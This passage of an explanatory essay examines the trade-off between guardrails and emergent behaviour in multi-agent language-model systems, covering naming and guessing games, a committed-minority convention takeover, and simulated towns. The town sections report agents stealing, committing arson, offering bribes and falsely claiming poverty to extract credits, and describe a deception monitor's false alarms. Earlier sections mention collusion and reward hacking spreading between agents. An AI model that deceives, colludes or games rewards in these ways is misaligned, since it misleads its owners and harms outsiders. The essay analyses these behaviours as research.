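# The trade-off between guardrails and emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

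## What guardrails and emergent behaviour are, and why they can conflict

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI programs act at the same time and respond to one another. Such groups can produce patterns that nobody planned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 case in which two simple pricing programs were selling a biology textbook on Amazon. Each adjusted its price in response to the other, and eventually both prices reached $24 million.

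Suppose one pricing program always asks 1% less than its rival and the other always asks 25% more. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million in a little over sixty rounds. Either rule makes sense for a shopkeeper, and the price spirals only because the two programs respond to each other. A price ceiling in either program would stop the spiral without any drawback, but limits on more capable programs usually have drawbacks, because the interactions that produce harm can also produce results people want.

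### Agents, societies and emergence

The Amazon programs followed simple rules, but from here on, "agent" means a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can take actions as well as answer. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the code around the model a "harness". The harness assembles the prompt, passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser, feeds the result back to the model and repeats until the task is done. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write that a chatbot deals only with its user, while an agent acts directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking site. They add that an agent, unlike traditional software, can adapt to instructions that leave out many details. In a group, an agent can fill in those details partly from what the other agents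 do.

An agent society is a population of agents that interact repeatedly in a shared setting. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that no one programmed and that no single agent shows alone. It may be useful or harmful. One example is a convention, a shared way of acting that holds because each agent expects the others to follow it. Hammond and colleagues do not count effects that are only the sum of individual actions, such as the flood of email when a thousand agents each send one message to the same address.

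People who report emergence may be making the weak claim that a group showed a pattern nobody planned, or the strong claim that the group has abilities or goals its members lack. (*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that other writers reserve "strong" for patterns that no one could deduce from the parts at all.) Hammond and colleagues illustrate the strong claim with termites. A colony has the collective ability to build a mound proficiently, even though a single termite may be unable to build one. It would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour very well, and in their view that is enough to justify saying that a group has a goal.

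Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that most such claims are too informal to dispute, and they propose a test. Take two agents, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y, such as the group's score. The information that the two together carry about the outcome splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

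Redundant information is available from either agent, and synergistic information only from both at once. Two coins make the idea plain. Let Y be whether they match: one coin tells an observer nothing about Y, and the pair settles it. For Riedl and Rosas, a system counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. For a group observed over time, one practical version measures how well the group's present state V predicts its own later state, and subtracts what each agent's present state predicts:

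Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

A positive Ψ points to emergence. A negative one settles little, because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that carries it.

The test's four-part equation has more unknowns than measurable quantities, so a researcher must first choose a definition of redundancy, and the available definitions rest on requirements that partly conflict. The test also misses some of what the weak claim covers. For example, once every agent follows the same convention, their behaviour is redundant by this measure, even though nobody designed the convention. Van Duijn and colleagues raise a further difficulty that no formula removes. All these models learned from human writing, so a group that seems to invent a market or a religion may be partly reproducing one from that writing.

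### Three places for a guardrail

A guardrail is any limit on what agents are inclined or able to do, whether it works by training, instruction, monitoring or a technical block. Limiting what agents are inclined to do makes a harmful act less likely, while limiting what they are able to do rules it out. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) also sorts guardrails by location: in the model, around one agent, or at the point of interaction.

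The developer, the company that trained the model, controls the guardrails built into the model. It can train the model to follow written principles or to refuse certain requests. This training applies wherever the model is used, so it gives some protection to everyone the agent deals with. But it only shapes how the model tends to behave, and attackers keep finding prompts that get past it. Someone dealing with a stranger's agent also cannot easily check how its model was trained.

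The controls around a single agent include a prompt with standing instructions, permissions for particular tools and files, a monitor that reads proposed actions and blocks some of them, and a sandbox, which is an environment wholly or partly cut off from the outside world. The agent's owner, meaning the person or organisation it acts for, usually chooses these controls, though in an experiment one party often runs every agent. The controls mainly protect owners from their own agents, which might delete files or make a payment nobody approved. Hyland-Wood and colleagues observe of one such tool that the owner can turn it off and that it gives the other parties no record they can check.

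The point of interaction is where one agent's action affects another agent or something they share. A marketplace that rejects any order above the buyer's credit limit has a guardrail there. The operator, who runs the platform or experiment where the agents meet, normally controls such guardrails. Hyland-Wood and colleagues prefer a shared record that every party holds and checks for itself, so that none has to trust an operator. Guardrails at the point of interaction protect the parties from one another. Guardrails in the other two places do this poorly once agents have different owners, because even a perfectly obedient buying agent bargains against the seller. Chan and colleagues compare the difference to road safety, where training programmes change drivers, while traffic lights and roundabouts govern how drivers meet.

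*Guardrails Between Agents* recommends a protocol that two of its three authors designed, so their enthusiasm for placing guardrails between agents deserves some skepticism. However, Chan and colleagues had argued for shared systems outside the agent almost two years earlier. In practice, a communication protocol is useless until both sides adopt it. Mechanical checks are also far more reliable at establishing which tool an agent called, and how often, than whether a message misleads.

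### Four kinds of freedom

An agent's freedom consists of what it may do, whom it may contact, what it may remember, and what it can affect outside the system. An invented example shows how these four parts differ. Ten restaurants use agents to buy vegetables from farms through one online wholesale market.

Some guardrails limit the actions agents can take. If the agents can only accept or decline a farm's listed price, very little can emerge. Allowing resale might lead to a trade in leftover courgettes that no one planned and that cuts waste, but it also lets one agent buy every tomato on Friday morning and offer them back at double the price. A ban on resale prevents both the hoarding and the trade that cuts waste.

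Messages between the agents allow restaurants on the same street to share a delivery van. They also allow the buyers to agree not to bid against each other, which leaves the farms with less money. This second pattern is collusion, which means cooperation between agents that the people responsible for them do not want. Here the market's operator objects to it, though the restaurants may not. Without messages, the agents could neither arrange the shared van nor openly agree to hold down bids. They could still collude without an explicit agreement, because agents that see one another's bids can learn that a low bid tends to bring low bids in return.

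Memory makes that quieter version stable. If one buyer breaks ranks this week, the others can punish it next week only if they have a record of what it did. Buyers also use these records to avoid farms that deliver rotten stock, so an operator who wipes them every night breaks up the bidding ring but also erases the farms' reputations.

Limiting the agents' freedom to affect the outside world removes consequences more than it removes patterns of behaviour. With access to a bank account and the farms' order books, the agents can keep ten kitchens supplied, but an agent that misreads "10 tomatoes" as "10 crates" will have ten crates delivered. The same trading patterns might well appear in a sandbox with play money, where nobody would lose anything or receive any food. How much the limit removes depends on the sandbox's permeability, which is how easily actions, money or information pass between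 it and the outside world.

An operator might instead allow messages about delivery and forbid messages about price. That would keep the van and stop the ring, provided the guardrail can distinguish the two kinds of message. But "Our cold store is full, so no tomatoes for us this week" could be an honest message about logistics or an invitation to keep bids low. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) says a constraint can fail by being too strong, too weak or in the wrong place. Its example of a misplaced constraint is an industrial platform that optimised each factory separately, which made the factories busier but deliveries across the supply chain slower.

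### Why control and invention pull apart

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described the general form of this problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), before language-model agents were common. The paper concerns open-ended search, meaning programs that keep producing new things without a fixed target. It compares two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the second, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it. The first society might publish the design of a weapon along the way, and the second would probably make poor progress. Because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will matter, a list of permitted research leaves out both good and bad surprises.

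Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that constraints become outdated as a system changes. A rule that suited a system in its first month may not suit it by the sixth. They also argue that parts which are each well aligned, meaning that they do what people intend, can interact in ways people do not intend. If so, even careful checks of individual agents are not enough.

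*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the boldest version of the argument, claiming that no agent society can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from people and unchanging safety. Even if that is right, isolation is the obvious one to give up. The claimed impossibility does not apply to a society that people can inspect and correct, so the argument is better read as a case for outside guardrails than as proof that freedom and safety exclude each other.

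Some guardrails make emergence easier. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the protocol that made large-scale online shopping possible by securing web traffic, and they expect something similar from systems that tie an agent to an accountable person. A farm in the invented market would sell more readily to an unknown agent if it could find out who pays the bill. A limit conflicts with emergence when it removes the interactions that a useful pattern depends on, but it may add interactions if it gives strangers a reason to deal with each other.

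### Who gains and who pays

The developer, operator and owner all have some say over an agent, but the fourth party, the outsider, has none. An outsider is affected by agents but neither runs the platform nor owns an agent on it. In the vegetable market, this might be a farm worker who loses shifts because the buyers' ring has pushed prices down.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, explain that owners will want to give agents more freedom because an agent is worth more the less its owner has to watch it. But the person who grants an agent permission to act is not always the person who needs a remedy when it makes a mistake. A booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, and the operator may have a complete technical log of the error while the passenger has no notice of it and no way to get it corrected. Sometimes the victim cannot even find the agent's owner.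 *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for everyone else. The company sees the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

Economists call a harm to people outside an arrangement an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates its size for agents by multiplying the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation (how far an error repeats before anyone stops it), then summing the result over every party the action reaches. Propagation separates an agent from a clerk, because a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, while an agent can go on making them until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The law of human agents has long dealt with the same relationship between a principal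 (the person for whom an agent acts), the agent and third parties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that rules wholly favouring principals would let them keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones.

Owners who decide alone will therefore tend to allow the agents more freedom than is good for outsiders. But a developer or operator who expects to be blamed for accidents, and gets little of the owners' profit, may allow too little freedom.

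How to classify a failure also depends on what people wanted from the agents. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, distinguish three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together, as when one driver keeps left and another keeps right. Conflict happens when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete or act independently. Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their taxonomy covers only the risk side of the trade-off. Remedies for one risk can also worsen another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an update from the same foundation, argues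 that training agents to work smoothly under direction may make them more likely to collude, while training them to resist exploitation may make them more aggressive.

The first question is how much independence to tolerate in a group of agents, given who bears the loss when it goes wrong. The second is how much freedom emergence needs, and which of the four kinds. The answers may conflict, because the least freedom that produces a useful pattern could be more than outsiders should have to tolerate. Evidence on these questions comes from laboratory games, simulated towns, work teams, a security incident, a public forum and markets. Proposals for policy and liability already assume some answer.

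## Naming and guessing games: group patterns under tight rules

Laboratory games are useful for finding how little freedom agents need for group patterns to emerge, because an experimenter can remove almost all of an agent's options and see whether a pattern still forms. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) did this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using the naming game, which earlier researchers had run with human volunteers.

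### How the naming game works

A program picks two agents at random from a group of 24 and shows both the same ten letters, reshuffled every time. Each agent chooses one letter as its "name" without seeing the other's choice. If the two names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Then the program picks another pair.

An agent's prompt contains an instruction to maximise its own points and a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points the agent won or lost. The prompt describes a 100-round game against a single "Player 2" and does not mention that the agent belongs to a group or that its partner keeps changing.

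The agents therefore have very little of each of the four kinds of freedom. They can pick one of ten letters, cannot choose whom they meet, remember only five interactions, and cannot affect anything outside the game. They also have no tools, so they are agents only in a limited sense.

Even so, every group came to use a single name. Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed by "population round" 15, and groups built on Llama 2 took longer. In a later paper, the same team defines a population round as containing as many pairings as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, 15 rounds is 360 pairings, or about 30 for each agent. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, and groups choosing from all 26 letters also agreed.

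A version with only two names, Q and M, shows how this happens. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched in its first interaction repeated the winning name 99.4% of the time, and one that missed switched 97.3% of the time. But if both agents switch after a miss, they merely swap names, and the group is no closer to agreement. Memory breaks the deadlock. Suppose each agent plays the name that its partners have used most often in its memory, and copies its latest partner if there is a tie. (This simplified rule picks the likelier choice in seven of the eight two-interaction histories that Ashery and colleagues list.) Four agents might then meet as follows:

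| Meeting | Names played | What A, B, C and D would play next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A and B | M, M | M, M, undecided, undecided |
| 2. C and D | Q, M | M, M, M, Q |
| 3. A and C | M, M | M, M, M, Q |
| 4. B and D | M, Q | M, Q, M, M |
| 5. A and B | M, Q | M, M, M, M |

A and B match by chance in the first meeting. C and D miss in the second and swap names, and B and D do the same in the fourth. In the fifth meeting A and B miss, but only B changes. A has already met M twice, so meeting Q once does not change its choice. B has now met M twice and Q once, so it goes back to M. After that, all four play M, and each new meeting strengthens the habit. Swapping M and Q throughout the table would make the same meetings lead to Q.

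Memory is the only one of the four freedoms that this process requires. Without it, each agent would make every choice as if it were its first, and the group's choices would match only by chance.

### Biases that appear only in groups

Luck decides between Q and M in the four-agent example, but it often did not in the real groups. The supplement to the paper's preprint, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), gives the counts. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, which is consistent with a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3 groups and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so Claude may have had no collective bias in the two-name game.

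The bias appears once agents have a memory of past interactions. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. The model's bias is therefore in how it reacts to certain histories, which an agent normally acquires only by playing, and not in a single agent's first choice. Llama 3.1 also showed a bias of this kind by its second interaction before it had undergone instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), so instruction tuning cannot be the whole cause.

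A tester can also make up the agents' histories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words for every possible memory. They used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than was practical to run with the models themselves. Many of the eleven word pairs were socially loaded. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same tendencies across all four models, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

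Larger groups were more predictable. The share of GPT-4o groups that chose "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. An equation for very large groups explains why. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

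The first term counts the agents that leave state k, and the double sum counts those that enter it. The equation has no random terms, so it predicts the same outcome for groups that start from the same mix. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome before this average behaviour emerges. The group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

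In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) conclude that group size can decide whether a convention counts as a norm. They define a norm as a regular behaviour that agents sustain by affecting something the others act as if they care about. Similar groups must also be able to settle on different behaviours. The 24-agent naming game meets this definition, though it meets the last condition only weakly because of the collective bias. Above the threshold size, the game fails that condition because every group that agrees settles on the same word. A very large society of identical agents may therefore have less room to invent its own conventions than a small one, but its operator could work out the result in advance.

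### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one name, then added a committed minority of agents that always played the other name. A minority below a threshold size caused some misses but changed little else, while a minority above it brought the whole group over to its name. The threshold depended on the model and on whether the group had started with the name its model favours (the stronger convention) or the other one.

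| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against the stronger convention | Against the weaker convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any agents pushing for the change. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, using agents with a shorter memory, so the comparison between models is rough. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reran the naming game on twelve small open-weight models and could estimate a threshold for seven. It was 20% for two of them and 30% or more for the other five.

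The committed agents played only permitted names, so a filter that checks moves one by one would have passed every move. A guardrail against this kind of takeover would have to limit how many agents one owner can bring in, or monitor the group as a whole.

A takeover may not need stubborn agents. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes naming games that mix models from seven families, in which the stronger model's convention wins. It attributes this to language models playing the majority name in their memory, which larger models do more consistently. In a mixed society, then, owners of weaker models might find their agents following conventions set by other people's agents.

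These thresholds come from a game that rewards agents for matching each other's choices, and such rewards produced conventions in much simpler programs decades ago. In other settings, agents' influence on one another varies a good deal. Agents on Moltbook, a public forum, affect one another only weakly, while agents in work teams readily pick up reward hacking (cheating on the measure of success) from a teammate.

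### Did the agents interact or remember?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions emerged. The models' training data probably covers coordination games, so the models may be reproducing a known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and advised repeating a name after a match. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge.

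The original team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They asked the models whether the game involved one partner or a whole population, and the models always answered one partner. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would keep using its first successful name. Different pairs would then settle on different names, and the group would never agree. No textbook specifies that M should beat Q either, or that a group should give up a working convention when a minority holds out.

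The reply is persuasive about which name the agents settle on and how a convention is overturned. It is less persuasive about why the agents coordinate so readily, which could well be a result of their training data.

Bin Tareaf's rerun suggests that both sides are partly right. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. In five of them, the first twenty interactions were all matches, always on the first name in the list, although random choices would match only one time in ten. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, which may explain why they appeared to match without negotiating. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention, up from 50, the fewest the detection rule allowed, but they still all settled on the same name.

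These agents seem to share a preference for a particular label, much as two strangers told to meet in Paris might both think of the Eiffel Tower, but they also adjust somewhat to one another. A shared preference cannot explain everything in the original study, which shuffled the lists from the start. Its Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters when they had no memory.

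The age of the models is a more serious limit on all this evidence. Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Bin Tareaf used only models that fit on one consumer graphics card. The agents also played only for points, so these studies cannot show how a biased convention would harm an outsider.

### A guessing game without any contact

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, removes even the pairwise meetings. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

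Agents do worse in this game when they all reason the same way. Suppose ten agents' numbers must add up to 127. If they all search by halving the range, they will eventually alternate between 12 each, for a total of 120, and 13 each, for a total of 130. To reach 127, seven agents must say 13 and three must say 12, but they have no way to arrange who says which.

Riedl used the game to test whether a group is more than its parts, first with the measure Ψ given earlier. In this game, the group's state Vₜ is its error in round t (the sum of the guesses minus the target), and agent k's state Xₖ,ₜ is its guess minus a tenth of the target. A positive Ψ means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the total from each agent's state taken separately.

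A second test takes agents two at a time and measures how much their present guesses reveal about their next ones only when an observer has both. A third measures whether agents are working towards the target, by asking how well any three of them together predict the group's next error:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl also computed every score on shuffled data and checked whether the real scores were higher.

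### Whether an instruction can create emergence

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt added an invented character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and asked agents to consider what the others might guess and who might be guessing higher or lower, and to adjust their own guesses "to complement the group".

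All three kinds of group, including the plain groups, scored above the baseline on Ψ, so some emergence occurred without special instructions. But this evidence comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, which is no more than expected by chance.

The third prompt changed the kind of coordination. I₃ was near zero in the plain and persona groups and clearly positive in the groups told to think about others. Agents in these last groups also differed more consistently from one another, with some tending to guess high and others low. But only 18% of these groups passed the pair test, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups. When the baseline was stricter, using simulated agents that halve the range and never coordinate, only the third prompt's groups showed an excess. Whether the instruction created emergence or redirected it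 therefore depends on the baseline.

The prompt came close to describing the solution, so it is unclear how much of the result was unplanned. However, it did not assign roles, and the agents still had to work out who would guess high.

None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly better at the game. In Riedl's runs with other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash groups succeeded 60% of the time with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the third prompt. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 11%, 14% and 5.5% of the time, so asking a weak model to think about others may hurt its performance. Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others might be doing until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. This small guardrail made the group work better. Riedl and Rosas present the GPT-4.1 result again in 2026, but it still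 needs an independent test because Riedl is an author of both papers and they rely on a single task.

Bin Tareaf's naming games show more clearly how an instruction can create a group pattern. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents never formed a convention with a neutral persona, but always formed one when the prompt described them as self-interested. Changing only the prompt's layout prevented conventions in groups of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. These groups formed conventions in 90% of runs when the persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same persona was written as a table. An operator who adds a written safety rule could likewise create or prevent a useful convention, through the prompt's layout as well as its content, and would notice only by watching the group.

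## Emergence World: simulated towns with written rules and no enforcement

Players in the naming and guessing games can only pick a letter or a number, so they cannot rob, help or injure one another. Researchers build simulated towns to observe that kind of behaviour. In 2023, a Stanford and Google team built Smallville, where 25 agents planned their days and socialised. In 2024, the start-up Altera released about a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft for Project Sid. DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026) lists occupations, merchants' markets and the beginnings of a religion among the results.

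*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours. The paper's own towns ran for 15 days without a break. In some towns, every agent ran on one company's model, while one town used a mixture of companies' models.

### How a town works

Each town has ten agents and more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents have the same names and roles in every town. For example, Flora is a resource strategist and Kade is a risk researcher. They act only through a set of more than 120 tools. Agents can walk and send messages anywhere, but they have to go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research.

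Every agent has three kinds of memory. A log automatically records what the agent sees, does and hears. A diary holds the agent's own summaries. Relationship labels record whom the agent regards as a collaborator or a rival, and how much it trusts them.

Agents constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three, and the regular way to earn more is a contest in which agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also ask its neighbours for credits or steal them.

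Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of the agents support it. In a full town, that means the proposer and six others. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, carries out the decision. The administrator can amend the constitution, permanently remove an agent, create a new one, or add a tool that the agents have written, once another model has reviewed the code.

The agents therefore have a great deal of the first three kinds of freedom (actions, contacts and memory) but much less of the fourth. News, New York's weather and web pages flow into the town, but the agents have few ways to affect anything outside it. For example, when one agent burned down a library, only other agents lost the use of it.

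### Rules on paper, crimes that work

Akkil and colleagues write that every agent received rules against theft, violence and arson in the constitution, the main prompt and the tool descriptions, but the texts they print only partly support this. The constitution's five original articles cover amendments, civic duties, accountability, identity and credits, and none of them forbids a crime. The main prompt calls physical violence criminal and theft illegal, but the only rule against arson is in the description of the arson tool. That description calls arson an extreme criminal act but adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which is closer to guidance on when to commit arson than to a prohibition.

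The crimes also worked. A successful thief took up to ten credits, and a fire closed a building for four hours. The researchers supplied these tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas. The software was quite capable of enforcing rules, since it rejected any vote cast away from the town hall, whatever the agent argued. It just did not enforce the criminal law. Agents could file complaints at the police station or vote for sanctions, but they had to organise any punishment themselves. (Hyland-Wood and colleagues later rebuilt the town with enforced rules.)

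Other parts of the prompt encouraged misconduct. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the passage that called violence criminal also listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to do so. A section headed "bias toward action" included a warning that passive observation would drain agents' energy. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was instructed to manufacture conflict, and the suggested methods included "physical confrontations". Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was instructed to take what it could.

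So the crime figures measure how each model handled contradictory instructions. They are useful for comparing models, because every town had the same prompts, but they are a poor guide to how often agents would commit crimes in a town whose prompts did not suggest crime.

### Five towns compared

Most of the figures below come from the paper. The crime totals, which cover the same runs, come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an announcement by Emergence AI, where Akkil and colleagues work.

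| Town | Survivors (of 10) | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Approval rate | Relationship types (of 20) | Public posts | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes | 98% | 5 | 249 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number | 55–85% | 9 | 281 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Highest of the five | Near 55% | 12 | 360 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals | High | – | 18 | 0 |
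| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Some proposals, no votes | No votes | 1 | 12 | 0 |

The mixed town's crime total is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, well short of 352. Intimidation may account for some of the gap, since it counts as a crime in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's online repository, but not under the paper's definition. However, the paper's own count for Kade includes an act of intimidation, so the difference in definitions may not explain the gap.

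Crime and survival were only loosely related. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but all the Grok agents died within four days, while every Gemini agent survived to the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and all died within a week because they did not take the actions needed to survive. An operator who looked only at the crime count would have ranked their town almost as highly as Claude's.

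### Did order cost variety?

The company sees a "creativity-stability tension" in these results. Its announcement describes the Gemini town as both the richest in ideas and the most violent, and suggests that agents optimised for creativity may be prone to instability.

The three towns with survivors give this idea some support, since the Claude town, which had no crime, seems to have been slightly less varied than the other two. It had the fewest relationship types and public posts. At least three agents visited 88% of its buildings, compared with 94% in the Gemini town and 100% in the mixed town. At least three agents used 73% of the ordinary tools, compared with 77% and 82%.

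Most of these gaps are small, though, and crime itself may have produced part of them. An agent has less reason to label anyone a rival if nobody has robbed it, and little reason to try the complaints tool. Even the large gap in relationship types shrinks once one allows for how often the agents used each type. Akkil and colleagues measure this with Simpson's index,

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of relationships that are of type i. D is the probability that two relationships picked at random (allowing the same one twice) are of different types. If a town used n types equally often, D would be 1 − 1/n, so each score can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common types. Claude's 0.65 corresponds to 2.9 types, Gemini's 0.68 to 3.1, and the mixed town's 0.81 to 5.3. By this measure, 683 crimes went with almost no extra variety.

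The Claude agents also invented more in one area, law, adding 32 articles to their constitution, compared with 15 in the mixed town and 12 in Gemini's. On the first day they passed a tax on inactivity, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. It is unclear how much of this was emergent. Flora, who proposed the tax, had a role description that already called for taxes and an economy that punishes inaction. The original constitution required proof for any claim of progress, so the rule about testable claims extended an existing requirement. However, Flora had the same role in the Grok town, where the agents added no articles to the constitution.

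Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, and at 98% the Claude agents seem to have had no opposition. The voting rule explains some of this. A law passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, so the other three never needed to vote, and any objections they had would not appear in the figures. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average, close to that limit. But only about seven votes in the whole run were against, and real opponents would sometimes have voted before a proposal passed. The Claude agents probably did agree with one another most of the time, despite an instruction in the prompt not to vote for everything.

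Among the disorderly towns, Grok's was violent but not inventive. Its agents published about four or five posts a day while they lasted, compared with roughly 17 a day in the Claude town. But a high post count is not evidence of useful ideas. Gemini's agents wrote a great deal, and Akkil and colleagues label their town a "shared hallucination" because its elaborate stories did not match anything that had happened there.

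The mixed town was the most varied and had about half as many crimes as Gemini's. Its agents ran on four different models, which is a simpler explanation for its variety than crime. In response to several deaths, the agents passed a proposal to create a newcomer called Lux, drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter explaining what Lux's arrival would mean to them. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

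The five towns' rankings by crimes and by posts have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two random rankings of five towns would agree at least that well more than one time in six, so the comparison is weak evidence that invention requires disorder. It also provides little evidence about what is lost by adding guardrails, because all five towns had the same guardrails and only the models differed.

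Agents rarely wrote new tools in any town. The Claude agents added one and used it six times, and the mixed town's agents added one and used it three times. Adding a tool also required more checks than any other activity, since each one needed a vote, a code review and a final inspection. These checks may have discouraged the agents, or the 120 tools they already had may have been enough. Finding out which would require running a town with an easier approval process.

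### Lies in the orderly town

Agents in the Claude town behaved worse than their crime count suggests. Akkil and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read all 70,489 actions in the five towns and flag possible deception, then checked the flags against the towns' records. The most common confirmed lie was false poverty, in which an agent announced that it had no credits and would soon shut down while the ledger showed it had credits to spend. The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other town. The mixed town had seven, Grok's had four and Gemini's had three.

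The ranking is less damning than it looks. One plea sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and all of the Claude town's flags, including 11 for openly declared experiments with false claims, came from about six episodes. The Grok town had its four cases in four days, nearly the same daily rate as the Claude town. The researchers could not check half of the flags in the Gemini town, where agents made claims such as having rewritten the ledger.

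Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but neither the prompt text nor the constitution they print bans it. The Claude agents obeyed every rule in the prompt, but some of them lied, which the prompt did not forbid. The operator of a model trained to respect explicit rules therefore has to think of all the rules.

The audit also shows the risk of relying on monitors. In the mixed town, the classifier raised 28 flags for deception, but the audit confirmed only 12 from the records. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft and arson that the classifier treated as false. Automatically penalising flagged agents would have punished victims for reporting crimes. Counting corrupt offers would also overstate how much corruption took place. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but the audit confirmed only two bought votes and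 no completed bribes across all the towns.

### Agents among other models' agents

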